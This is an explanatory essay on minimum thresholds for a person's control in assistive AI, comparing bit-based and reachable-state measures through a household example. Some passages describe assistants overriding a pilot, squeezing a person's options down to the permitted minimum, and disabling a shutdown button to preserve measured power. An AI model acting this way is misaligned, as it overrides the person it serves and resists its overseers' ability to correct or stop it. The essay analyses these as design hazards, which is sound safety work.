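# Setting minimum thresholds on a person's control and options in assistive AI

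## What it takes to set a minimum on a person's control

Assistive AI is software that acts for a particular person and helps them do things they would otherwise find difficult or impossible. It can run on a phone, in a robot or in the control system of a building. *Position: Assistive Agents Need Accessibility Alignment* (2026), a paper on assistants for disabled people, discusses systems that read prescription labels or book rides. In one failure it describes, an assistant books a ride to an unverified location without asking for confirmation. The person may then end up somewhere they did not choose, which reduces the control the assistant was meant to extend.

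A designer can guard against such losses by requiring the assistant to keep the person's control over their surroundings at or above a minimum, called the threshold. The person's level is their score on the chosen measure of control at a given moment, so the requirement is level ≥ threshold.

Three of the proposed measures of control matter most here. Empowerment is the largest amount of information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry into the later state of their surroundings. Each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes the person can reliably choose between. A reachable state is a condition of the world that the person can bring about within the period the measure covers, called the horizon. Attainable utility is how well the person could do at a given goal if they pursued it from their current situation.

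### A household with 16 places

Suppose a person can reach 16 places in and around their home, including the rooms on two floors, a cellar, a laundry room, a roof terrace, the garden and the street outside. An assistant controls the doors and the lift. It normally opens them when the person asks, but it can also keep them shut. The person reaches all 16 places with certainty, meaning that whichever one they pick, they always get there within 15 minutes.

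The assistant has other duties too, such as keeping the heating bill down and preventing falls. Open doors can work against both.

### Control as something to increase

Most research on assistance and control sets no minimum and treats control as something for the assistant to increase. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) introduced one such method, called Assistance via Empowerment. Earlier assistants tried to infer a person's goal from their actions and help them reach it, which fails when there are many possible goals or when the true goal is not among those the assistant considers. Du and colleagues instead rewarded the assistant for raising the person's empowerment, a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. The assistant's reward is the sum of two terms, one for general duties such as avoiding collisions, and one equal to the person's estimated empowerment multiplied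 by a weight that the designer picks.

In one of their illustrations, which is close to the household case, a robot operates doors A to D and the person wants to go through C. A robot that guesses goals may wrongly guess B. A robot that raises empowerment opens both B and C, because each gives the person somewhere new to go. Opening A or D would not add to the person's control, because A is too small for them and D leads to the same place as C.

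Du and colleagues first tested their empowerment assistant on a simulated person trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. With the person in the centre of the grid, an assistant that inferred goals succeeded in every trial when one of its two candidate goals was right. Its success rate fell to 55% when neither candidate was right, and to 50% when it treated every space as a possible goal. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but the person needed 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.57 when the goal-inferring assistant had the true goal among its two candidates.

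They then asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with the help of an AI copilot. Participants landed successfully 33% of the time when the copilot's reward included the empowerment term and 17% of the time when it did not. Empowerment takes too long to compute in real time, so the copilot instead used the spread of positions that the lander reached in ten random simulated continuations. Participants' comments suggest that the steadier flight came with some loss of control over the left and right thrusters. Participants rated their control of the lander higher with the empowerment copilot (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after Du and colleagues corrected for the number of survey questions. The experiment therefore provides good evidence that the empowerment term improved landings, but weaker evidence that it gave people more control in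 a sense they would recognise.

Later work kept the same form. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, trained a robot in a small grid world to increase a person's power to reach a wide range of goals. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch a key, unlock a door that the person could not open, and step out of the way. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applied the idea to language-model coding assistants. The 18 participants in its user study preferred the empowerment assistant to a strong baseline 78% of the time.

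### Control as a requirement

If an assistant only gives weight to a person's control, a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh it. Suppose the household assistant earns one point for every place the person can reach, and five points for the heating it saves by locking three of them. Locking them loses three points and gains five, so the assistant does it. Doubling the weight raises the loss to six points, which prevents the locking, but a saving worth seven points would still outweigh it. A required minimum rules out any action that takes the person below it, however large the saving.

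Du and colleagues found that when the weight on the pilot's control was too high, their copilot tended to override the pilot and hover in the air, presumably because a hovering lander has more options than a landed one. With a minimum requirement, the assistant has no reason to increase the person's control beyond the threshold at the expense of what the person is trying to do.

Methods for training under requirements already exist. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) argued that specifying a reward and separate constraints can be more convenient than getting the right behaviour from the reward alone, and gave systems that work physically around people as an example. Their algorithm guarantees that a neural network nearly satisfies its constraints at each step of training, so small breaches remain possible.

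In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) define a measure of long-term human power. They briefly remark that a robot could use it as a constraint while optimising something else, which is close to the household's rule. For example, the robot might have to keep power from ever decreasing, or only keep it at or above its starting value. If a neighbour gives the person access to a courtyard, raising the number of places they can reach from 16 to 17, the first rule raises the minimum to 17. The second leaves it at 16, so the assistant may later shut the courtyard again.

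Their measure also combines the power of everyone the robot affects, so one person's gain can partly offset another's losses. A minimum that protects one person has to be based on that person's own level of power.

In the same remark, Heitzig and Potham warn that such a constraint might be impossible to satisfy. They do not develop the idea, and restrict their analysis to robots that softly maximise power, which means they choose an action more often the more long-term power it leaves people with. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) supports the warning by noting that an agent often cannot keep its initial state reachable, because some changes are irreversible. If a flood ruins the cellar for good, the assistant cannot bring the count back to 16, and a rule that demands 16 gives it no guidance about what to do instead. A usable rule has to cover that case, for example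 by counting only the losses that the assistant causes.

### What the requirement leaves open

A designer who requires an assistant to keep a person's control at or above a threshold must still decide how to measure control, over what time horizon, how to model the person's behavior, what reference level to use, what number to set as the threshold, and who may change it.

Which losses count depends on how control is measured. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, studied simulated assistants that help one person and in doing so reduce a bystander's control. They point out that an assistant can weaken a person's influence over events without cutting off access to any state, and that measures based on reachability would miss this loss. For example, if a home lift answers only half of a person's calls, the person can still reach every place, so a plain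 count stays at 16, but their choice has less effect on where they end up.

A short horizon can hide a loss just as completely. If the measure covers only the next minute, it may never include the garden and the street, so shutting the lift doesn't lower it. Du and colleagues left the horizon as a free parameter, and Yang and colleagues set it to three steps on a five-by-five grid. Heitzig and Potham give less weight to goals that take longer to attain, with no sharp cut-off. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) gives a theoretical reason to look far ahead. It proves that, under certain assumptions and with a sufficiently long horizon, raising a person's effective empowerment also raises a lower bound on the (squared) reward they obtain on average across possible goals. Because the result concerns an average, a person whose one important goal lies behind a locked door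 could still do badly.

Empowerment is the largest amount of information that a person's actions could carry, and effective empowerment is the amount they carry given how the person actually behaves. Using effective empowerment therefore requires a model of what the person does. Yang and colleagues explain the idea with two agents locked in separate rooms, one of whom has a key. They write that the agent with the key has more control even if it chooses not to leave. That is true of empowerment, but under their formal definition of effective empowerment, a key that its owner never uses adds nothing. By the same logic, an assistant could lock a cellar that the person never visits without reducing their effective empowerment. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the threshold should protect the life the person leads or the options they have.

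Models of behaviour also differ in how competent the person is. Yang and colleagues simulate people as path planners who head efficiently for their goals. Heitzig and Potham allow for mistakes. In their model, a very long menu can lower a person's measured power, because someone who chooses imperfectly attains each option less reliably as the menu grows. An assistant that maximised empowerment would offer as many options as possible. For a person with memory problems, adding a seventeenth place could count as a gain under one model but not the other.

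A relative threshold also needs a reference level, such as the level on the day the assistant was installed. Yang and colleagues instead use the level under an assistant that acts at random. They found that, compared with this baseline, the bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of generated layouts, depending on the assistant's abilities and objective.

The work on empowerment as an objective is little help in choosing a minimum, because an objective does not need one. The minimum should not be chosen on the assumption that the person will normally be well above it. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) models an organisation that divides work between people and AI systems under a rule that people must do at least a certain share. If every person costs more than some available AI system, after adjusting for risk, every optimal division gives people exactly the minimum share. A larger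 share can also be optimal only when costs are tied. The model is about labour, but by analogy the same pressure can act on a household. If every open door counts against the assistant's objective because of heating or supervision, a capable optimiser will reduce the person's control to the minimum and keep it there, so the minimum becomes the control the person actually has.

Finally, someone must have the authority to change the threshold, which could be the person, a carer, the manufacturer or a regulator. There is a case for not giving the assistant this authority. Heitzig and Potham predict that a robot which maximises human power would in most cases disable a button for destroying it, because its destruction would permanently reduce the power of the person it helps. An assistant required to keep a person's control above a minimum could act similarly if that control depends on its services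 and the rule counts its removal as a loss.

### Four ways of fixing the number

Designers can fix the number in at least four ways:

- They can take a fixed fraction of the person's current level, such as 90%.
- They can let the person set the threshold.
- They can use a population norm, a level taken from the measured distribution of control in a comparison group.
- They can require a worst-case guarantee, which puts the minimum on what the person can still secure for a goal, whatever the assistant does within stated limits.

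Suppose the household assistant must keep the person's control at or above 90% of its current level, and it proposes to keep the cellar, the laundry room and the roof terrace locked from now on. This would leave 13 places that the person can still reach with certainty. Whether the threshold allows the change depends on whether control is measured in bits, reachable states or attainable utility.

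## Thresholds measured in bits

A 90% threshold measured in bits allows the household assistant to keep the three places locked. With all 16 places open, the person's empowerment is 4 bits, so the threshold is 3.6 bits. With 13 open, their empowerment is 3.70 bits, which is still above the threshold. The person loses almost a fifth of their places but only 7.5% of their bits, because each bit represents a doubling of the number of open places.

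### Empowerment as channel capacity

In information theory, a channel carries an input at one end to an output at the other, as a telephone line carries speech. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) apply this idea to an agent and its surroundings in *Empowerment*, the standard introduction to the subject. The input is the agent's actions, and the output is what the agent can later perceive. In assistive AI, the agent is the person being assisted.

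Let A be the person's action and S the state that follows it. The entropy H(S) is the uncertainty about S in bits, calculated as −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s). H(S|A) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the action. The difference between them is the mutual information, the amount that the action reveals about the state:

I(A;S) = H(S) − H(S|A)

Its value depends on how often the person takes each action, written p(a). Empowerment is the highest value that any choice of p(a) can produce, which is the capacity of the channel:

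Empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A;S)

The p(a) that achieves the maximum is used only to calculate empowerment. Salge and colleagues point out that empowerment concerns what an agent could do, so the agent need never choose its actions according to p(a).

If each action has one certain result, H(S|A) is zero, because knowing the action is enough to know the state. That leaves only H(S) to maximise. H(S) is highest when all N reachable states are equally likely, and it then equals log₂ N, which is 4 bits for 16 places and 3.70 bits for 13.

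The number of bits also depends on which differences between states count. Salge and colleagues describe a grid with a box in the middle that the agent can push. If the agent's sensors register only its own position, empowerment is the same everywhere. If they also register the box's position, empowerment rises near the box, even though the agent can't do anything new. A designer therefore has to decide which outcomes count before setting a threshold in bits.

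A badly chosen list lets trivial options stand in for important ones. Suppose the household's list included the colour of a lamp as well as the person's location. The assistant could lock 12 of the 16 places and supply a lamp with four colours. Four places times four colours makes 16 outcomes, so the level would still be 4 bits. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this. Goals do not appear anywhere in the definition of empowerment, and an assistant that maximises it can prefer an interface with unlimited influence over things that serve none of the person's possible goals. (They compare it with a measure of power, also in bits, that is built from goal attainment and so belongs with attainable utility.)

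### What a percentage of the bits protects

Losing k bits divides the number of options by 2^k. If a person currently has N options, a threshold at a fraction f of the current level requires them to keep at least f × log₂ N bits. This equals log₂(N^f), so they must keep at least N^f options. The table shows the results for a 90% threshold when every outcome is certain.

| Options now | Bits now | 90% of the bits | Options that must remain | Share the assistant may remove |
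|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.58 | 2.33 | 6 | none |
| 16 | 4 | 3.6 | 13 | 19% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 9 | 512 | 50% |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 18 | 262,144 | 75% |

The same percentage of bits protects a smaller share of a person's options as the number of options grows. Someone with six options or fewer cannot lose any, while someone with about a million can lose three quarters of them. In the household, the threshold allows at most three locked places, because a fourth would leave 12 places, or 3.58 bits, just under the 3.6 required.

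A threshold set as a percentage of bits works well for controls that combine but poorly for long lists of alternatives. Twenty independent light switches have 1,048,576 combined settings, or 20 bits. An assistant that disables two of them removes three quarters of the settings, but the person still controls 18 of the 20 switches, so 90% seems a fair description of what is left. If the options are instead 1,048,576 books in a digital library, a 90% threshold lets the assistant remove 786,432 of them.

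A designer who wants the same protection regardless of the number of options can limit the loss in bits instead of as a percentage. Allowing a loss of at most 0.15 bits preserves about 90% of the options, whether there are 16 or a million. The household proposal fails this rule because the person would lose 0.30 bits. All of these figures assume a fixed reference level, since resetting it after each change would let the losses compound.

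### Unreliable actions

Empowerment also falls when actions become less reliable. Suppose a person chooses between two rooms and ends up in the wrong one 10% of the time. If they choose each room equally often, which maximises the information their choice carries, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about where they end up. Knowing their choice still leaves 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so their empowerment is 0.53 bits. With fully reliable actions it would be 1 bit, so they have lost almost half of it even though they can still reach both rooms.

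The same calculation accounts for a home lift that responds to only half of the person's calls, which a plain count of places misses. Suppose that eight of the 16 places need the lift, that there is time for one call within the 15 minutes, and that a failed call leaves the person in the hall, one of the other eight places. Empowerment drops from 4 bits to 3.30, about as much as the person would have with ten fully reliable places. This is below the 3.6-bit threshold, so the assistant may not let the lift become this unreliable, even though it may lock three rooms outright.

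The answer changes if the person can call again. If there is time for three calls, each with an even chance of succeeding, a journey fails one time in eight and empowerment recovers to 3.72 bits, above the threshold. Whether a calculation includes these repeat attempts depends on how it treats feedback. Most of the work that Salge and colleagues review uses open-loop empowerment, in which the agent chooses a whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a closed-loop version, in which each action may depend on what has happened so far. Closed-loop empowerment is never lower than open-loop empowerment, because a person who can react can also follow any fixed sequence. A designer should use the same version for both the reference level and the current level.

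### How far ahead the measure looks

Salge and colleagues illustrate the effect of the horizon with a maze of 10 by 10 cells, where at each step the agent can move in one of four directions or stay where it is. With a horizon of one step, the agent can reach at most five cells, so an agent shut in a room whose walls are one step away scores the same as an agent in an open field. With five steps, empowerment ranges from 3.46 bits in the most enclosed cells to 5.52 bits in the best connected, or from 11 to 46 reachable cells. With 100 steps, the agent can get from any cell to any other, so every position scores log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits.

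A long horizon therefore hides delay. If the household's measure covered a full day, the assistant could make every journey take an hour without lowering the level. Under the 15-minute horizon, the same delay would leave the person with no choice of destination, so the level would be zero.

A longer horizon usually also adds options, which weakens a percentage threshold. In the maze, a 90% threshold over five steps protects 9 of the 11 cells reachable from an enclosed position (82%) but only 32 of the 46 reachable from the best position (70%).

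The amount of computation required still pushes designers towards short horizons. With five actions available at each step, there are 3,125 possible sequences over five steps and nearly ten million over ten. Salge and colleagues note that the computation quickly becomes infeasible when outcomes are uncertain.

### When habit alone breaks the threshold

Effective empowerment is the mutual information I(A;S) under the person's actual action distribution p(a), rather than the maximum over all possible distributions. It cannot exceed the entropy of the person's actions, which is zero for someone who always does the same thing. That person therefore has zero effective empowerment, however many options they have.

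A milder routine is also enough to fall below the household's threshold. Suppose the person goes to the kitchen half the time and splits the other half evenly among the remaining 15 places. Their choices then carry 2.95 bits. If the designer set the threshold at 3.6 bits, assuming the person would use all 16 places equally, the rule counts as broken even though the assistant has locked nothing.

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* defines effective empowerment as how much the person's next action affects the future in each state, added up over time. If the state includes the time of day, a person who always goes to the kitchen at eight and the garden at three has no effective empowerment at either hour, even though they do different things during the day.

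A relative threshold is especially vulnerable to this. Someone who has just moved in may try every room, which sets a high reference level, and then settle into a routine. Their level falls because they have learned what they like. The doors are already open, so the assistant cannot restore the level by opening them. Disrupting the routine could restore it, but that would be unwelcome.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that the information in a person's actual behaviour can never exceed the capacity, while the capacity can be large even when that information is zero. If both measures use the same outcomes and horizon, a person whose effective empowerment is above a fixed number of bits also has empowerment above it. Effective empowerment can therefore give false alarms about capacity but, if measured exactly, not false reassurance.

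Researchers use mutual information under the person's current behaviour, rather than capacity, mainly because it is easier to estimate. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* explains that only samples of current behaviour are available. Capacity depends on what would happen if the person did things they never do, and records of daily life contain little about that. These records can also mislead. Suppose the assistant unlocks the garden on dry days, and the person only heads for the garden on dry days. In the log, the person gets there every time they try, but on a wet day they would find the door locked. Salge and colleagues therefore require evidence from interventions, or some other way of ruling out a common cause such as the weather.

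### Calculating the level from a model

An estimate that is too low stops the assistant from doing something harmless, while one that is too high lets the person fall below the threshold unnoticed. With a relative threshold, the reference level is also an estimate, so an error can do damage by affecting the two estimates differently.

If the designer has a table giving the probability of each outcome for each action, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm computes the capacity. It starts by giving every action the same probability. For each action, it measures how far the resulting outcomes differ from the average over all actions. It then shifts probability towards the actions with distinctive outcomes, and repeats these two steps until the answer settles. In the example of the half-working lift, equal probabilities give 3.02 bits. Shifting probability away from the lift journeys and the hall, towards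 the seven other places that do not need the lift, raises the answer to 3.30 bits.

Each value the algorithm reaches on the way up is the information carried by some possible pattern of behaviour, so none exceeds the true capacity. Stopping early therefore makes the level look too low, which is the safe direction for a threshold in bits. But if the table lists a locked door as open, the algorithm will compute a level that is too high. Salge and colleagues warn that the quality of an agent's model of the world can skew its estimate.

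A table built from too few trials also tends to give a high reading. If the designer tests each choice only once in the two-room example with a 10% error rate, the two tests lead to different rooms 82% of the time. In those cases, the table shows two perfectly reliable actions worth 1 bit instead of 0.53. Salge and colleagues explain that with sparse samples, each action appears to have exactly one distinguishable result, and the estimate rises to its maximum in every situation. A threshold would then appear to be met everywhere.

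### Counting end states and measuring their spread

In their grid experiments, Du and colleagues avoided the full calculation by sampling 1,000 trajectories and taking the logarithm of the number of different end states. Without randomness, this count cannot exceed the true number of reachable states, so any error is an underestimate. When outcomes are random, the method can overestimate a person's options because it counts two results of the same action as two options. For example, it would score the two unreliable rooms at a full bit.

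The method also cannot measure more than about 10 bits, because a thousand trajectories can end in at most 1,000 different states, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10. This limit can hide a large loss when the threshold is relative. Suppose an assistant cuts a person's options from 1,048,576 to 100,000. The true level falls from 20 bits to 16.6, which is 83% of the reference level and breaks a 90% threshold. If the samples fall evenly over the options, about 995 of the 1,000 end states will still be different, so the reading falls only from 9.97 bits to 9.96 and the threshold appears to be easily met.

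With human pilots, Du and colleagues measured the spread of positions as the variance of the sampled end positions. This proxy assumes that noise is the same everywhere and small compared with the effect of the actions. In the grid, when blocks trapped the simulated person in a corner, the person reached the goal 99% of the time with the proxy and 100% with the count, but needed an average of 8.79 steps with the proxy and 5.24 with the count. Du and colleagues attribute the occasional failures to inaccuracies in the proxy, which can lead the assistant to block the goal.

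Variance is a poor proxy for empowerment when setting a threshold because it increases as the reachable places get farther apart, even if there are fewer of them. Suppose 16 places lie at equal intervals along a street, numbered 1 to 16. If the person can reach all of them, the variance of the positions is 21.25. If the assistant closes everything except the two ends, the variance rises to 56.25, while empowerment falls from 4 bits to 1. Any minimum variance met at the start would still be met after the person had lost 14 of their 16 options. Random disturbances that move the person around also raise the variance.

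This weakness matters less when the proxy is used as a reward, as Du and colleagues intended, than when it is used for a threshold, which requires an accurate value. A reward only has to rank states in roughly the right order, and in their comparison on a simulated pendulum, the proxy peaks in the same upright position as empowerment.

### Continuous movement

For quantities that vary continuously, such as positions, speeds and joint angles, the number of bits depends on an assumption about noise. Without noise, capacity can be infinite, since a single real number can store any amount of information, so researchers add noise to the model. *C-STEP* (2026), a paper on safe control of mobile agents, shows that when the underlying system is deterministic, the width of the added noise shifts the capacity of every state by the same constant. The width therefore doesn't affect which state scores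 highest.

The shift does affect thresholds. For a single continuous quantity, halving the assumed width of the noise adds one bit to every reading, so a person at 3.5 bits would move to 4.5 and clear a 4-bit threshold without gaining anything. Percentage thresholds are affected too. A fall from 5 bits to 4.4 leaves 88% of the reference level and fails a 90% threshold. With half the noise, the same fall runs from 6 bits to 5.4, which leaves exactly 90% and passes. Only a limit on the number of bits lost gives the same result in both cases. A designer has to base the assumed noise width on something real, such as the smallest movement that makes a difference to the person.

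Dividing the continuous range into bins gives a finite count but introduces errors. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and the designer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.5 the agent can end up in either of two bins, but at 1.0 it cannot leave the one it is in. It therefore appears to have more control at 1.5, although the line is the same at both points.

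A faster method assumes that small changes in action produce proportional changes in outcome. It splits the action into independent directions and uses an algorithm called water-filling to put the most effort where the response is strongest relative to the noise. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) still uses water-filling, with added sensor noise to keep the capacity finite. *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control* (2026) combines it with linear approximations so that a controller can use empowerment when planning. Salge and colleagues give no error bounds for the linear approximation, which describes the person's immediate surroundings. It may not account for a locked door a few metres away, and the reading would then be too high.

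### Learned estimates

For text, web pages and other settings where nobody can list the states, researchers train neural networks to estimate the information. Du and colleagues mention earlier work that used variational approximation to find a lower bound on empowerment. In this approach, a network usually predicts the action from its result. More accurate predictions imply that the action carried more information, and a poor network gives a low estimate. The lower bound is guaranteed only for the average over all possible data, so a network that has memorised a small sample can still give an estimate above the true value.

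*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* instead estimates an upper bound on the person's control. It uses a pre-trained language model to estimate how unpredictable the person's next piece of text is, since an action cannot carry more information than its own unpredictability. An upper bound cannot show that someone meets a minimum threshold, because a bound of 5 bits is consistent with a true level of 1. The problem is worse when the language model is bad at predicting how a particular person writes, because their text then looks less predictable and they appear to have more control.

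*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) reports the most thorough test of a learned estimator. It measures the effective empowerment of AI agents, not of people, but the method needs only a record of observations and actions. The system, EELMA, turns each observation and action into a list of numbers and trains networks to pick out the true later observation from a set of random ones, once using only the current observation and once using the action as well. The estimate is how much knowing the action improves the networks' performance.

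Song and colleagues tested EELMA on two text games small enough to calculate the true values directly, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Its estimates for individual states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with those values. The typical error was 0.056 bits in the grid and 0.158 in the puzzle. When a language model reworded the observations so that the same state appeared under many descriptions, EELMA's errors stayed low, at 0.048 and 0.127 bits. Direct counting, which treated every new wording as a new state, had errors of 0.302 and 0.438 bits.

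This accuracy is good enough to rank states but too coarse to enforce a 90% threshold. In a related experiment with the puzzle, agents that reasoned step by step had an average effective empowerment of 0.29 bits. A 90% threshold would allow a drop of 0.03 bits, about a fifth of the typical error for a single state. Errors partly cancel in an average over many states, but a person's level at a given moment must be estimated for a single state.

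The estimate also varies between training runs. On tasks from a simulated copy of Reddit, three runs of EELMA for the same model gave 0.472, 0.426 and 0.366 bits. The lowest is 78% of the highest. If the designer took the reference level from one run and the current level from another, the variation between runs alone could make a 90% threshold appear breached or hide a real loss.

EELMA does not give a guaranteed bound either. Each of its two training objectives is a lower bound on an information quantity, but the estimate is the difference between the two learned scores. Their errors need not cancel, so the estimate can be too high or too low. Song and colleagues say that the approximation is not guaranteed when the number of random comparisons is finite or the training is imperfect. In one experiment, the average estimate for failed login attempts was −0.094 bits, although true mutual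 information cannot be negative.

Some of the high readings came from agents that had little useful control. On the Reddit tasks, one model went to outside websites in about 40% of its attempts, and the variety of pages it reached inflated its score. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the many different error messages that resulted raised their EELMA scores above a larger model's. A person who presses buttons at random on a confusing interface could get a high empowerment score for the same reason.

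EELMA is more convincing as a detector of large changes. Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a simulated shop's administration site, so agents had to find and enter a password. Valid login entries averaged 0.268 bits, clearly more than failed ones. If the method transfers to people, it might detect that someone has lost access to an account, even if it could not determine whether they still have 90% of their former control.

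### What samples can certify

To be sure that a person is above a threshold, a designer needs a lower bound that exceeds the threshold and is very unlikely to be wrong. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved a limit on such bounds. If a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N samples, and is correct at least 99% of the time whatever the underlying probabilities are, then with 50 or more samples its bound will be at most 2 ln N + 5 nats at least 96% of the time. A nat is 1.44 bits, so the limit for 1,000 samples is about 27 bits.

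A sample provides very little information about rare outcomes. If 1,000 samples all show different outcomes, the range of possible outcomes might be practically unlimited. But 150 million equally likely outcomes, which amount to only 27 bits, would also produce 1,000 different results more than 99% of the time. A method that has to be right in both cases cannot report more than 27 bits.

This limit applies to every method that makes no assumptions about the probabilities, whereas the 10-bit ceiling applies only to counting 1,000 end states. The theorem does not rule out certifying the household's 4 bits with 1,000 samples, but it does not guarantee that 1,000 are enough. The limit becomes prohibitive where people have very many options, as in writing. Certifying 100 bits would take at least 90 trillion samples. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) likewise states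 that the number of samples must grow exponentially with the information. Switching to a related measure is unlikely to help, since *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (2025) derives a similar limit for a wider family of information measures.

McAllester and Stratos propose an estimator that calculates two entropies separately and subtracts one from the other. It can handle larger values, but they state that it guarantees neither an upper nor a lower bound, so it could make an unmet threshold look met. Newer estimators also lack such guarantees. *Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026) estimates channel capacity to measure how strongly one part of a system influences another. It lists its sources of error and describes the list as an accounting of approximations, not a guarantee for finite samples.

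A designer with extra knowledge about the setting can get around the theorem. In the household, the designer knows that the list of 16 places is complete and can send someone to try each door and call the lift many times. Nobody can draw up such a list for a person whose assistant manages their correspondence, so a threshold in bits would rest on an estimate that no one can certify.

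## Thresholds measured in reachable states

A 90% threshold measured in reachable states does not allow the household assistant to keep the three places locked. The person would keep 13 of their 16 places, or 81%. Since 90% of 16 is 14.4, the person must keep at least 15, so the assistant may lock only one.

A percentage threshold on a count protects the same share of a person's options however many they have. In the digital library of 1,048,576 books, a 90% threshold on the count lets the assistant remove up to 104,857 books, compared with 786,432 when the threshold is in bits. But the count is too strict for controls that combine. Disabling one of 20 light switches halves the number of possible settings, which breaks the threshold even though the person still controls 19 switches.

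### Counting states within a horizon

The simplest level is the number of states the person can reach within the horizon. When outcomes are uncertain, the designer must also decide what "can reach" means. For example, the home lift answers half of the person's calls, eight of the 16 places depend on it, and there is time for one call. The person can reach 16 places if any chance of arriving is enough, eight if arrival must be certain, and 8 + 8 × 0.5 = 12 if the probabilities are added up. The lift passes a 90% threshold only on the first reading.

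A sum of this kind can also take account of delay. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for ways to stop an AI agent from doing needless damage while it carries out a task. They define the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N]

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, N is the number of steps it takes to get to y, and the discount factor γ is a number up to 1. If γ is 1, R is the highest achievable probability of ever reaching y, however long that takes. If γ is below 1, each extra step lowers R. Adding up R over all states gives a discounted count of reachable states.

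Suppose each step is a minute, γ is 0.95, and the 15 places other than the person's current one are each two minutes away. Each of those places adds 0.95², or about 0.90, to the level, and the current place adds 1, for a total of 14.54. If the assistant makes every journey take an hour, the level falls to 1.69. A plain count of the places reachable within a day would stay at 16.

The discount factor determines how much delay the assistant may impose. With γ at 0.95, it can stretch the two-minute journeys to four minutes, but five would break the 90% threshold. With γ at 0.99, it can stretch them to 13 minutes.

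Discounting also allows shorter journeys to offset the loss of places. If the assistant locks two rooms and cuts the remaining journeys to one minute, the level is 13.35, which is 92% of the original. The threshold on the plain count rules out this change. A person who wanted one of the locked rooms gets little from reaching the others sooner, so a designer may prefer a plain count combined with a separate limit on journey times.

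### Relative reachability

The number of reachable states, like a level in bits, can stay the same while the states themselves change. If the assistant locks the garden, the street and the roof terrace but opens three storerooms, the person can still reach 16 places. Krakovna and colleagues raise the same problem for empowerment.

Their own measure, relative reachability, compares the two situations state by state:

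d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(reference; s) − R(now; s), 0)

Here |S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over all of them. A state that has become easier to reach contributes zero, so gains cannot cancel losses. The three storerooms would not make up for the garden, the street and the roof terrace.

Krakovna and colleagues developed the measure because earlier methods only checked whether the agent could return to a particular state, such as the one it started in. These methods gave any irreversible change the maximum penalty, whether the agent had broken one vase or a hundred. The relative reachability penalty grows with the damage. With two vases there are four states: both intact, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. Breaking one vase puts two of the four states out of reach, for a penalty of 1/2, and breaking both puts three out of reach, for a penalty of 3/4.

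One test used a grid where the agent had to push a box aside to reach its goal. The shortest route left the box stuck in a corner, while a slightly longer one left it movable. Both routes made it impossible to restore the starting position exactly, so the older penalty treated them alike and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability, the agent took the longer route.

A designer has to change two things to turn this into a threshold on a person's control. First, R must describe what the person can reach. The original measures what the agent can reach, so an assistant that locked the person out of the cellar but could still enter it itself would record no loss. Second, the designer must divide the loss by the number of states the person could reach at the start, rather than by the number of states in the model. If the model contains 160 states and the person could reach 16 of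 them, locking three gives a score of 3/160, or under 2%. Dividing by 16 instead gives 19%, which is over the 10% that the threshold allows.

Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact calculation is not feasible beyond small grids, and suggest using a set of representative states instead. The result then depends on which states the designer chooses.

### Cupboards and the front door

Suppose the front door is the only way to both the street and the garden. Shutting it leaves the person able to reach 14 of 16 places, or 87.5%, which is below the threshold. If the designer also records each kitchen cupboard as a state, the street and the garden make up a smaller share of the total, so shutting the door can meet the threshold.

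| What the designer records | States now | States left with the door shut | Share left | 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 places | 16 | 14 | 87.5% | fails |
| 16 places and 4 cupboards | 20 | 18 | 90% | passes |
| 16 places and 10 cupboards | 26 | 24 | 92.3% | passes |
| 16 places and 24 destinations beyond the street | 40 | 14 | 35% | fails |
| Every combination of 16 places and 10 cupboards, each open or shut | 16,384 | 14,336 | 87.5% | fails |

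The home and the loss are the same in every row. Counting four cupboards is enough to mask the loss of the front door, while counting shops and friends' houses makes the door account for almost two thirds of the total.

Recording combinations keeps the share at 87.5%, because the cupboards multiply the states on both sides of the comparison. However, it creates a different distortion. If one cupboard jams, the number of combinations halves to 8,192, so the jammed cupboard counts as a 50% loss, compared with 12.5% for the shut front door.

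### Grouping, weighting and listing

One remedy is to group similar states. If all ten cupboards belong to a single state called "kitchen", the list is back to 16 and shutting the front door fails again. But a group counts as reachable if the person can reach any part of it, so the assistant could lock the cupboard that holds their medicine without lowering the level.

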